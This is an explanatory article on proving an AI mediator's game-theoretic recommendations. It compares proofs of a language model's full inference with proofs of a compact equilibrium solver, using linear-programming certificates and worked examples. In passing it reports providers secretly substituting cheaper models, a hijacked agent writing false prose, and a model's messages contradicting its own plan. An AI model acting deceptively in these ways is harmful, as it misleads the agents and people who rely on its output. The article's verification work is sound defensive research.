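# Proving a Compact Recommendation Algorithm Instead of a Language Model's Full Inference

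## What does it mean to prove a mediator's recommendation?

In game theory, a mediator is a party that privately recommends an action to each player of a game. The players are free to ignore the advice, so a mediator helps only if following it is each player's best choice. An AI system can fill this role for other software agents. They describe a situation to it, perhaps in ordinary language, and it recommends an action to each of them. The system's operator announces a recommendation rule, which is the procedure that turns a description of the game into recommendations. Each agent then receives a single recommendation and has to decide whether the rule produced it.

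With a cryptographic proof, an agent can check how a mediator's recommendation was computed without trusting the operator. In one design, a language model writes the recommendation, and the operator gives a full-inference proof, which covers the model's whole run from prompt to last word. In the hybrid design, the language model only parses requests or drafts text, and a compact algorithm, such as an equilibrium solver, computes the binding recommendation. The operator then proves only the algorithm's computation.

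The mediators discussed here only recommend moves, but some researchers use the word for something stronger. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, a mediator moves on behalf of every player who delegates to it.

### A game with a mediator

Two players each choose to yield or to dare. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff, the second is Player 2's.

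| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player prefers to dare while the other yields, but both lose everything if both dare. Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria (situations in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone). In two of them, one player always dares and the other always yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and both dare one time in nine.

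A mediator can do better by drawing a pair of actions at random, where both players yield with probability 1/2, only Player 1 dares with probability 1/4, and only Player 2 dares with probability 1/4. It then tells each player only their own action. Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013) describe a trusted mediator in the same way in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*.

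Player 1 gains nothing by disobeying if Player 2 obeys. If she hears "yield", the mediator drew either both players yielding (probability 1/2) or only Player 2 daring (probability 1/4), so Player 2 yields with probability 2/3 and dares with probability 1/3. Obeying gives her (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3, and daring gives her (2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 0) = 14/3. If she hears "dare", Player 2 has heard "yield", so obeying gives her 7 and yielding gives her 6. The same holds for Player 2 by symmetry. Each player averages 5.25, compared with 4.67 in the symmetric equilibrium without a mediator.

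A probability distribution over joint actions under which no player gains by disobeying the action recommended to them is a correlated equilibrium. The test consists of obedience constraints, one for each player, each recommended action *a* and each alternative *a′*:

Σ over *b* of p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

Here *b* runs over the other player's actions, p is the mediator's distribution, and u is the payoff of the player who hears *a*. For a player who hears "yield", the sum is 1/2 × (6 − 7) + 1/4 × (2 − 0) = 0, and for one who hears "dare", it is 1/4 × (7 − 6) = 1/4. With two players and two actions each, there are four constraints. A coarse correlated equilibrium meets the weaker condition that no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation.

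The equilibrium depends on keeping each player's instruction private. If Player 1 heard "yield" and also learned that Player 2 had heard "yield", she would dare and get 7 instead of 6. The mediator therefore must not give Player 1 any evidence that reveals Player 2's instruction.

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so a recommendation rule must pick one as well as satisfy obedience. In this game, "Player 1 always dares, Player 2 always yields" is one equilibrium. Drawing each of the three collision-free outcomes with probability 1/3 is another, and it pays each player 5. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) treats the mediator as an extra player who commits to a strategy, and looks for the equilibrium that is best by a stated objective. For Yield/Dare, such a rule could select the correlated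 equilibrium with the largest total payoff and draw from it. Solving a small linear program shows that this equilibrium is the distribution given earlier, with a total payoff of 10.5.

### Why a mediator might cheat

An operator might break the announced rule to favor a paying client, here Player 1. Before each round it secretly tosses a coin. On heads it follows the rule, and on tails it tells the client to dare and Player 2 to yield. The client's average payoff rises from 5.25 to 6.125, and Player 2's falls to 3.625 (own calculation). The rigged distribution mixes two correlated equilibria, so it is also a correlated equilibrium, and Player 2 would have no reason to disobey even if he knew about the coin. A proof that the recommendations are obedient would therefore still succeed, even though the operator has broken the part of the rule that selects the equilibrium.

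Researchers often study mediators with interests of their own. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, model a mediator that does not know the players' payoffs and sees only the outcome of each round. They prove that it can still use recommendations and payments to steer players who learn from experience towards its preferred equilibrium, while its average payment shrinks to zero. This mediator deceives nobody, but the result suggests how much a mediator can gain from choosing the equilibrium, and so why agents would want to hold it to the choice it announced.

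Player 2 cannot detect the rigged coin from one recommendation. He hears "yield" in 7/8 of rounds instead of 3/4, and a single "yield" is consistent with either frequency. He would need roughly a hundred rounds of the same game to tell the two frequencies apart with a 5% chance of error either way (own calculation), and he would lose about 160 points over those rounds.

The other motive is to save computation, and the evidence for it comes from hosted language models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain why a provider might bill for a large model and run a cheaper one, or the same one at lower numerical precision. They trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from the text of their lower-precision versions, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider can also substitute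 on only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most replies untouched. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that a client cannot see from the reply whether the provider skipped layers, truncated the context, reduced the reasoning budget or returned a cached answer. None of these papers covers mediators, but a recommendation in Yield/Dare is one word long, so it gives a statistical test even less evidence than a paragraph of text does.

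If the agents instead rely on an outsider they trust, that outsider might leak their secrets. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) gives the example of Goethe, who left his secret minimum price for a new poem with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that amount.

The players could instead generate the recommendations between themselves, without a mediator. Wang and colleagues show that if the protocol must withstand a cheat with unlimited computing power, two players who send messages simultaneously can safely produce only distributions whose correlation comes entirely from a signal they both see. The Yield/Dare distribution is not one of these (own application of their theorem), because any shared signal that produced it would tell one player too much about the other's instruction. Other protocols assume that cheats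 have limited computing power, but Canetti and colleagues warn that such joint computations give players new moves to threaten with, and that a large enough coalition can corrupt the result. These protocols also often require much more computation than a proof. Together, these problems make a fair case for keeping the mediator and making it prove its work.

### Commitments and proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing them. If the operator published a commitment to the eight payoffs of Yield/Dare before the round, it could not later pass off different payoffs as the original. It could commit to the billions of weights of a language model in the same way. The operator can then prove statements about the committed data without ever revealing the data.

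The prover (here, the operator) produces the proof, and the verifier (here, an agent or anyone acting for it) checks it. A proof system is sound if a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts this chance, called the soundness error, at 2⁻¹⁰³ for a recent system that proves language-model inference. Such guarantees usually rest on assumptions, for instance that certain computational problems are hard and that a cheating prover does not have an unrealistic amount of computing power.

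A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Canetti and colleagues give the example of a seller who commits to a secret price. The buyer names the most she would pay. If that is below the price, the seller proves only that the price is higher, and the buyer never learns by how much. In Yield/Dare, the proof should show Player 1 that the mediator derived her "yield" correctly, and reveal nothing about Player 2's instruction beyond what her "yield" already implies.

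A proof system can be sound without being zero-knowledge, and Sable is an example. Its proofs reveal some numbers from inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so he recommends the system for open-weight models and for auditors. FlashProve, the inference-proof system that Anthropic announced in November 2026, hides the weights. For a mediator, the more immediate reason to need zero knowledge is to keep the players' instructions private, since a single proof that revealed the other player's instruction would spoil the round.

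### The two statements

The full-inference proof establishes that committed model W produced text y from input x. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes in general terms how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Solberg states the claim exactly as y = F(W, x, r), where F is a fully specified integer version of the model's computation and r is a random seed that the server did not choose. The seed matters because language models usually pick each word partly at random.

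Other systems fit the same general description but prove looser statements. In Song's version, the provider shows that it holds a record of a computation consistent with the committed model, hidden prompts included. The share of the computation that falls outside rounding tolerance must stay below a public threshold, and so must the share of words that break the sampling rule. The default threshold is one half, which is loose enough that anyone relying on such a proof should ask what threshold was used.

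For Yield/Dare, x would contain the game description and the mediator's instructions, and y would contain the two recommendations. The payoffs would appear only as text in the prompt. If the model mistakenly recommended Dare to both players, the statement would still be true, and an honest operator could prove it.

The hybrid's proof establishes something else: *this recommendation satisfies the announced rule for committed game G.* For Yield/Dare, G is the table of eight payoffs. Under the total-payoff rule, the statement breaks down into these claims:

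- The mediator's distribution satisfies all four obedience constraints for the payoffs in G.
- No other correlated equilibrium of G has a larger total payoff.
- The mediator drew the pair of actions from that distribution with a seed it could not steer.
- The action that Player 1 received is her part of that pair.

This list does not include the language model's weights, so the computation to be proved is smaller. Advice to both players to dare could not pass verification, because the distribution gives that outcome probability zero. The proof does not establish whether G describes the agents' real situation.

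The closest published work to this statement is a short sketch by Canetti and colleagues. In it, a principal commits to a mapping from random bits to pairs of actions and proves in zero knowledge that the resulting recommendations are obedient. After a random draw, she gives each player a private recommendation and a proof that it follows from the committed mapping. The principal wants to keep the rule secret, so the players learn only that its recommendations are obedient. A mediator with a publicly announced rule must also prove the second claim in the list, because the rigged coin satisfies the first.

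Both designs need a seed that the operator does not control. Otherwise, the operator could try seeds until one produced "dare", then truthfully prove that the recommendation followed from that seed. To prevent this, Canetti and colleagues have the parties contribute random numbers, which are combined into a result that is random as long as one contributor is honest.

In Yield/Dare, the seed can be a number from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 mean both players yield, 2 means only Player 1 dares, and 3 means only Player 2 dares. The mediator and both players each pick a number in this range, and the seed is the remainder when the sum is divided by 4. The mediator commits to its number and never reveals it, because a player who knew the seed could work out the other's recommendation. The players must also commit to their numbers before either reveals one. Otherwise, Player 1 could collude with the mediator,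 wait for Player 2's number, and choose her own to make the seed 2.

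## How is the work divided between the language model and the small algorithm?

In the hybrid design, the language model handles ordinary language and a small algorithm makes the decision. Suppose two companies' software agents share a network link. Each can send at half speed (yield) or full speed (dare), and the link fails if both choose full speed. With the same payoffs as before, this is Yield/Dare. One round with a hybrid mediator could run in seven steps. No published system performs all seven, so the sequence combines parts that researchers have built separately.

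| Step | What happens | Binding? | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | Each agent explains its situation in ordinary language | No | No |
| 2. Formalise | The language model writes down the players, actions and payoffs | No, this is a draft | No |
| 3. Commit | The agents approve the game, and the operator publishes a commitment to it | Yes | The proof refers to this commitment |
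| 4. Solve | The algorithm computes the distribution that the announced rule requires | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Draw | The mediator uses the joint seed to pick a pair of actions | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Send | The operator sends each agent its own action in a signed message, with a proof | Yes | The message carries the proof |
| 7. Explain | The language model may add a few sentences of explanation | No | No |

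Until step 3, the agents can correct the draft. If the model has written 4 where a company's agent meant 6, the agent can object and the model can try again. After the commitment, nothing the model writes can change the recommendation. The proof takes the committed game as given, so the agents have to catch any wrong payoff before the commitment.

A strong language model could attempt step 4 itself. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, had ten models play against the exact equilibrium in 27 solved games. None beat it, but one played about as well. A solver is still preferable because it is small enough to prove and gives the exact distribution.

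Ordinary code also handles step 5, because *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that no tested model reliably produced prescribed probabilities without a randomisation tool.

### The model as parser, proposer or writer

A language model that only parses stops at step 2. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) built such a system in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*. Their model reads a description of a game and first works out what each player cannot observe. It then writes code that builds the full game tree, and if the code fails, it receives the error message and tries again. Gambit, a standard game theory program, can then compute the equilibria from the tree. With models no newer than GPT-4o, the best version got every game right in two test sets: 18 games of the researchers' own, and a second set of mostly simple two-player games described in many different ways.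 To turn this into a mediator, an operator would commit to the finished tree and prove what the solver did with it.

A language model can go further and propose the solution itself, which a small checker then accepts or rejects. Suppose the model suggests that both players yield with probability 0.6, and that each player dares alone with probability 0.2. The total payoff would be 10.8 instead of 10.5, but the checker rejects the proposal because a player told to yield would do better to dare. For that player, the obedience constraint comes to 0.6 × (6 − 7) + 0.2 × (2 − 0) = −0.2, and it must not be negative.

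The agents do not have to trust the proposer, because the checker uses only the proposed numbers and the committed payoffs. The same numbers would give the same result whether they came from a frontier model, a conventional solver or a guess. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, traces this approach to proof-carrying code, in which the producer of a program supplies a proof that it is safe and the user verifies the proof with a small checker. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar division to energy scheduling. Language models propose when to charge and discharge a battery, and the verifier and fallback procedure stay the same whichever model is used.

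A bad proposer can still waste time, so the operator needs a fallback, such as a conventional solver. The checker also has to test the whole rule. A proposer could submit the rigged coin's distribution, which is obedient but has a total payoff of only 9.75 (own calculation). Testing obedience alone would not reveal that 10.5 is possible, so the proposer also has to supply an optimality certificate, a set of extra numbers that lets anyone confirm that no better equilibrium exists.

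A model that only writes comes in at step 7, after the algorithm has decided. The best-known system with this division is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combines a planning algorithm with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses a move for Cicero. It then gives the language model two planned moves, one for Cicero and one for the message's recipient, and the model writes a message to fit them. At the end of the turn, Cicero plays the planner's latest move. In 40 online games against people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played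 more than one game.

Cicero's planner would still be hard to prove. It depends on neural networks that estimate how good a position is and imitate human players, and some of its predictions use the conversation as input. Moving the decision out of the language model makes it easy to prove only if the algorithm that replaces the model is small.

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) used a standard equilibrium solver instead. They treated a conversation as a game in which each move is an instruction to a language model, such as proposing a certain day for a meeting or writing in an assertive tone. The solver chose the instruction and the model wrote the message. They tested this on 200 generated games across debates, meeting scheduling and fruit trading. A player who switched from an unguided model to the solver's advice gained 0.106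 on average in debates, where a win was worth 1, and just under 0.04 in the other two settings. When both players followed the solver, they could gain only about a quarter as much by changing strategy again.

In these experiments, a language model also supplied the payoffs by reading and scoring each finished conversation. A proof of the solver's computation would have used those scores as inputs without showing that they were right.

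### Keeping the model away from the final action

Several newer systems let a language model call a solver but leave the last step to the model. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call a poker solver, read the result and then state its move. Over 100 games against an equilibrium-based opponent, it lost 3 chips in a simple form of poker and 5 in a more complex one. The same model without the solver lost 68.5 and 101. The researchers attributed the remaining loss to occasional errors in calling the solver.

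A hybrid mediator can avoid one source of such errors by having ordinary code copy the action from the solver's output into the signed message. If the language model passed the action on instead, the agent might receive a different action from the solver's answer that the proof covers.

The same problem would arise in *Symbiotic Agents* (2025), where language-model agents negotiate service agreements for a mobile network through a central mediator. A small optimiser computes a range for the best agreement and adds it to every agent's prompt, including the mediator's. The agents then negotiate in words, so the range influences the agreement but doesn't determine it. *ASTRA* (2025), a negotiating agent, uses its optimiser more directly, applying linear programming to find offers that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off.

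None of these systems, from Cicero onwards, attached a cryptographic proof to its decisions. *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommended such proofs for local tools and smaller models within an AI agent, but judged them too computationally demanding for language models with billions of parameters. Researchers have since built systems, including Sable and FlashProve, that prove the inference of large models, so the computational demands need to be compared again.

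### When the rule depends on the model's predictions

In mediators that help people agree on a text, a voting rule can replace an equilibrium solver. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is one example. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked small groups, usually of five, to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select which statements the group would see. The participants then ranked those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner. After they criticised the winner, the machine drafted revised statements and the group voted again.

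In a comparison with 439 participants, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. An operator could prove with little computation that the votes in that election were counted correctly, since the voting rule is a short algorithm. But the ballots are a language model's predictions, and the proof would not show that they match what the participants think. When participants rank the statements themselves, the proof could cover every step from their ballots to the winner.

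In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that selects a few statements to represent the opinions of a large group. They prove that it will not ignore any sufficiently large subgroup of like-minded people, provided that a language model answers two kinds of question perfectly: how much a given person would agree with a given statement, and which statement would best suit a given set of people. The researchers then tested how well a real model answers these questions. In a trial on abortion policy, they condensed the views of 100 US residents into five statements and matched a new sample of 100 people to them. Of the new sample, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

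*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops the original paper's assumption that the language model answers perfectly. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, and the algorithm does not need to know how large the errors are. The algorithm accepts a proposed statement only if it has enough supporters, and longer statements need more. With 100 participants and a limit of 100 words in total, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. In tests on drug reviews and a public consultation, the system did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

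This resembles the checker in Yield/Dare, but here a language model also predicts who supports each statement. Participants therefore have to trust the model, even though a simple rule accepts or rejects its proposals. In Yield/Dare, the checker's only other input is a table of payoffs that the agents have approved. A mediator's guarantee can also weaken gradually. For example, if every payoff in the committed game is within 0.1 of the true value, no player can gain more than 0.2 on average by disobeying a recommendation (own calculation).

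### Why agents should act on the signed message

The message in step 6 should have a fixed format, with separate fields for the commitment to the game, the round number, the player, the action and the proof. The operator's signature shows who sent the message, but not whether its contents are true. As *PCM* puts it, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." The proof adds evidence that the action follows from the committed game and the announced rule.

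The accompanying explanation can be false even when the signature and proof are valid. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for claims that agents send each other. An attacker who takes over an agent can make it write false prose, but cannot make it produce a valid proof of a false claim. The paper's system also ties each proof to a single request and to the two agents involved. A mediator needs a similar safeguard, because otherwise the operator could resend last round's "yield" to Player 2 with a proof that was valid at the time.

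A model can also write prose that contradicts the action even when its operator is honest. Experts rated Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged about 93% consistent with its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter to catch contradictions, but in a test it caught only 65% of them while removing 24% of all messages. Gemp and colleagues had a separate model guess which style of argument the solver had requested, and it guessed correctly for 75 of 100 debate messages. In one poker hand that Dai and colleagues examined, a model correctly reasoned that it should fold, but then raised.

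In the network example, suppose Player 2's message contains the action "yield", but he reads in the explanation that the link is free and he can send at full speed. If he follows the explanation while Player 1 obeys an instruction to dare, the link fails and both get nothing. The agent's software should therefore verify the proof, read the action from its field and not act on the explanation.

Even an accurate explanation could spoil the round by giving away the other player's instruction. Cicero's designers had a similar problem, since a message based on its real plan could reveal an attack to the victim. They estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and blocked the harmful ones. A mediator can more simply withhold Player 2's action from the model that writes Player 1's explanation.

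### What if the mediator needs judgement?

The hybrid works only if the agents can state the rule they want, but some of what a good mediator does may be hard to state as a rule. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts traditional negotiating software, which maximises an explicit payoff function, with language-model agents that reframe a dispute, make concessions and look for creative compromises. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* argues that language models can handle varied input because they do not follow fixed rules, and that common ground often comes from a new idea that goes beyond people's initial opinions.

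A mediator in the network example might ask whether one company could send its data overnight. If it could, both could use full speed and the conflict would disappear. The solver would never find this solution, because the table contains only "yield" and "dare".

The hybrid can allow some of this creativity before the commitment. The language model could suggest "send overnight" as a third action, and the solver would work on the larger game once the agents had approved the new action's payoffs. Gemp and colleagues similarly let their system add new tones, such as "angry" and "enthusiastic", to the list of instructions and then solve the game again.

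Judgements about fairness are harder to include in a simple rule. The total-payoff rule ignores whether one company has already waited all week, or gave way last time in return for a promise. The agents could write a longer rule, but they would have to foresee which circumstances might matter. Much of a simple rule's success may also depend on a model's judgement. The Habermas Machine, for example, has a compact voting rule, but the ballots were predicted by a model that the researchers had trained on people's preferences. The essay reports that this model outperformed a much larger general-purpose one.

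Agents who want this kind of judgement would have to let the language model decide. A proof of the model's full inference could show them that the operator ran the promised model, but they would still have to trust the model to judge well.

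## What exactly should be proved about an equilibrium solver?

An operator could prove either that its solver ran each step correctly on the committed game, or only that the resulting distribution is the one the rule specifies. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach with Otti, a compiler that translates optimisation problems into a form that proof systems can handle. The paper compares this to sorting, where a prover can show that a list is in order without showing which program sorted it.

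Proving that the answer is an equilibrium takes much less computation than proving that the solver ran correctly, and it also protects the agents from bugs in the solver. But some games have several equally good answers, so the operator can pick the one it prefers and still produce a valid proof.

### The best equilibrium as a linear program

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is a linear program because the payoffs are known and only the probabilities are unknown. It has one variable for each joint action and one inequality for each obedience constraint.

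In Yield/Dare, let p(YD) be the probability that Player 1 yields and Player 2 dares, and likewise for the other three pairs. The players' payoffs add up to 12 if both yield, 9 if exactly one dares and 0 if both dare. The mediator therefore has to maximise

12 p(YY) + 9 p(YD) + 9 p(DY) + 0 p(DD)

subject to these conditions:

- Player 1, told to yield: −p(YY) + 2 p(YD) ≥ 0
- Player 1, told to dare: p(DY) − 2 p(DD) ≥ 0
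- Player 2, told to yield: −p(YY) + 2 p(DY) ≥ 0
- Player 2, told to dare: p(YD) − 2 p(DD) ≥ 0
- The four probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative.

The solution is the mediator's distribution from earlier, which assigns probabilities of 1/2 to YY, 1/4 each to YD and DY, and 0 to DD, for a total payoff of 10.5.

The same conditions work with other objectives. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain that a solver can optimise any linear objective over the correlated equilibria in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) points out that a malicious designer could use this to maximise one agent's payoff or minimise everyone else's. The announced rule therefore has to name the objective, and the proof has to use it.

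### A certificate for Yield/Dare

Checking the four constraints shows that this distribution is obedient. Showing that no other obedient distribution gives a higher payoff is harder, because there are infinitely many of them. Duality, a basic property of linear programs, gives a short proof.

Each obedience constraint gets a nonnegative multiplier. In an obedient distribution, the left side of every constraint is at least zero, so adding each left side, times its multiplier, to the total payoff cannot reduce the total. If the new sum is at most 10.5 for every joint action, its average is also at most 10.5, and so is the total payoff of every obedient distribution.

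For Yield/Dare, the multipliers are 0.75 on each player's "told to yield" constraint and 0 on the other two.

| Joint action | Total payoff | Added by the multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 12 | −0.75 − 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 9 | 2 × 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 9 | 2 × 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Both dare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No sum exceeds 10.5, so no correlated equilibrium can have a total payoff above 10.5. The mediator's distribution achieves exactly 10.5, so it is optimal. This bound is also a multiplier, for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1.

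The distribution and the multipliers together form the optimality certificate. To accept it, a checker needs three things to hold:

- **Primal feasibility:** the distribution satisfies every condition of the linear program.
- **Dual feasibility:** no obedience multiplier is negative, and no joint action's sum exceeds the ceiling.
- **Equal values:** the distribution's total payoff equals the ceiling.

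An honest operator can always pass. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2019), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, set out the two standard results behind this. Weak duality means any valid multipliers give an upper bound on the objective, and strong duality means some choice of multipliers makes that bound equal to the optimum.

The rigged coin from earlier fails. Its total payoff is 9.75, so the operator would need multipliers that give a ceiling of that amount. Each "told to yield" multiplier could be at most 0.375, or a sum for "only one player dares" would exceed 9.75. The sum for "both yield" would then be at least 12 − 0.75 = 11.25, which is above the required ceiling (own calculation).

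In this game, the certificate also shows that the optimum is unique. The sum for "both dare" is below the ceiling, so any optimal distribution must give that outcome probability zero. The two positive multipliers mean that both "told to yield" constraints must equal zero, so p(YD) and p(DY) are each half of p(YY). Only one distribution meets these conditions, so the operator cannot choose among several optima to suit itself.

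### Why proving the solver's run costs more

Most proof systems of this kind work on arithmetic constraints, each a single multiplication equation, and the number of constraints largely determines the proving time. Angel and colleagues use a small example to show why checking a result takes fewer constraints than computing it. Dividing 30 by a secret number x inside the proof takes a long chain of multiplications. If the prover instead computes the answer r outside the proof and supplies it, the proof needs only one constraint, r × x = 30.

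The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is expensive to prove for three main reasons:

- **Loops:** simplex repeats a step until it finds no further improvement, and nobody knows in advance how many steps that will take. The constraints have to be written before the run, so the compiler must allow for some large maximum and include every step up to it.
- **Memory:** simplex keeps its numbers in a table and decides during the run which row and column to use next. Proving that the program read the right cell can make the set of constraints many times larger.
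- **Real numbers:** proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so a single multiplication of two decimals can take hundreds of constraints.

An earlier compiler produced over a million multiplication gates for a linear program with three variables and three equations. On the researchers' machine, it could not handle more than five variables, and Yield/Dare has four.

Otti leaves the solver out of the proof. A developer writes the linear program in a version of the C programming language. Otti derives the dual problem, whose variables are the multipliers, and writes a checker for the three conditions. It turns only the checker into arithmetic constraints. An ordinary solver then finds the distribution and the multipliers at full speed, and the prover gives them to the checker as hidden inputs. Otti proved the smallest problems in its tests in about a tenth of a second.

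Most of the remaining work goes into proving inequalities. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, as hours do on a clock, so −2 becomes the prime minus 2 and "less than zero" has no direct meaning. *Zero-Knowledge Verification of Transaction Guides for P2P Energy Trading in Distribution Networks* (Kim, 2026) uses the standard remedy, which is to have the prover write the number in a fixed number of binary digits. Small positive numbers fit, but negative numbers don't because they have wrapped around to enormous values. With 32 digits per number, Yield/Dare takes about 550 arithmetic constraints, more than 500 of them for the 16 inequalities (own calculation, excluding the commitment and the random draw).

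Kim's system is close to what a mediator would need. In it, a utility tells households that trade electricity how much each may feed into the network or draw from it. The utility calculates these limits with a linear program, using private data about its power lines. The households have reason to distrust the utility, since their trading may reduce its sales. Kim's proof covers the whole calculation, including that the limits are optimal, but it takes the private data as given.

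In one test, the utility cut a low-priced seller's limit to zero after making the proof. This would have reduced trade from 1.570 to 1.184 megawatts, but the verifier rejected the altered limit because it did not match the proof.

A checker can also have bugs, as Angel and colleagues acknowledge about Otti's, but this is an easier problem than a faulty solver. Oertel (2026) explains in *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization* that modern solvers are too large and complex to prove correct in full, but that a checker can be small enough. For some simple algorithms, the program itself can be proved correct once and for all. Merten, Bagnall and Stewart did this in *Verified Learning Without Regret* for a learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. But proving a program correct doesn't show that the operator used it, so the agents would still need a proof of the run or of the answer.

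### When several equilibria are equally good

Suppose the two companies also have to agree on a data format. If both choose format A, Player 1 gets two points and Player 2 gets one. If both choose format B, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. A mediator can tell both to use A with probability q and both to use B otherwise. Each player then knows that the other got the same instruction, so neither gains by disobeying.

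Every such distribution has a total payoff of 3, whatever q is. They all have the same certificate, in which every obedience multiplier is 0 and the ceiling is 3, because no pair of actions has a higher total payoff. An operator could therefore recommend A in every round and prove each time that it had maximised the total payoff, while Player 2 got an average of 1 instead of the 1.5 he would get from an even split.

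*Extreme Equilibria* (2026) calls an objective non-degenerate if it has a single optimum, and shows that a small change to a degenerate objective can rule out equilibria that are mixtures of others. For example, if Player 1 got 2.01 points from format A, the tie would disappear. But ties arise naturally in the disputes that agents bring to a mediator. If a game treats both players alike and one of its best equilibria favours Player 1, its mirror image, which favours Player 2, must be equally good.

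#### A tie-breaking rule

The announced rule can specify which optimum to choose. Goemans and colleagues put the variables in a fixed order and take the optimal solution with the largest first variable, breaking ties by the largest second variable, and so on. They were concerned with a similar problem of trust, in which a central authority that picks cryptographic settings for everyone might choose ones with a secret weakness.

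To prove that a solution is the right one, they add a tiny bonus ε to the first variable's weight in the objective, ε² to the second's, and so on. The changed program has only one optimum, so an ordinary certificate of optimality is enough. In the format game, with A first and B second, recommending A every time scores 3 + ε. An even split scores only 3 + (ε + ε²)/2, so it is no longer optimal.

This rule takes away the operator's choice, but here it picks the outcome that is worst for Player 2. Whoever writes the order decides the dispute, so the agents should agree on it before they know whom it will favour. The bonuses must also be extremely small. Under their formula, ε is at most 2⁻³² for the format game, and the fourth variable's bonus is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ (own calculation). Otti keeps only 32 binary digits after the point, so it would lose most of these bonuses.

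Goemans and colleagues mention a slower alternative, a sequence of linear programs with a certificate for each. A mediator could use this to break ties more fairly. It would first prove that the best total is 3, then maximise the worse-off player's expected payoff among the equilibria that reach 3. That payoff can be at most 1.5, half the total, and only the even split reaches it. Larger games could still have ties after this step, and the rule would then need a final tie-break.

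#### A strictly concave objective

Another fix is to use an objective that rewards spreading probability out. The correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also one. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the fact that a strictly concave function has exactly one maximum on such a set. Its examples of such functions include entropy, which measures how unpredictable the draw is, and the Gini measure, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

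Entropy alone is a poor rule for choosing an equilibrium in the format game. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the players choose different formats in about 41% of rounds, and the total payoff falls from 3 to about 1.78 (own calculation). Entropy works better as a tie-break among the equilibria with the largest total payoff, where it selects the even split.

A maximum-entropy equilibrium is also awkward to prove. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) shows that its probabilities are exponential functions of the obedience multipliers. These probabilities are usually irrational, so a proof system that works in whole numbers can only approximate them. The multipliers may not be unique, but this isn't a problem because the distribution is unique. The Gini measure needs only multiplication, and its optimal probabilities are fractions whenever the payoffs are. It also selects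 the even split, so it looks like the better choice for a mediator that must prove its work.

#### Proving the run after all

The operator could instead name a particular solver in the announced rule and prove that it ran that solver correctly. A deterministic program gives one answer for each game, even when many answers are optimal. But the operator must not control any of the program's inputs, such as the starting point or a random seed.

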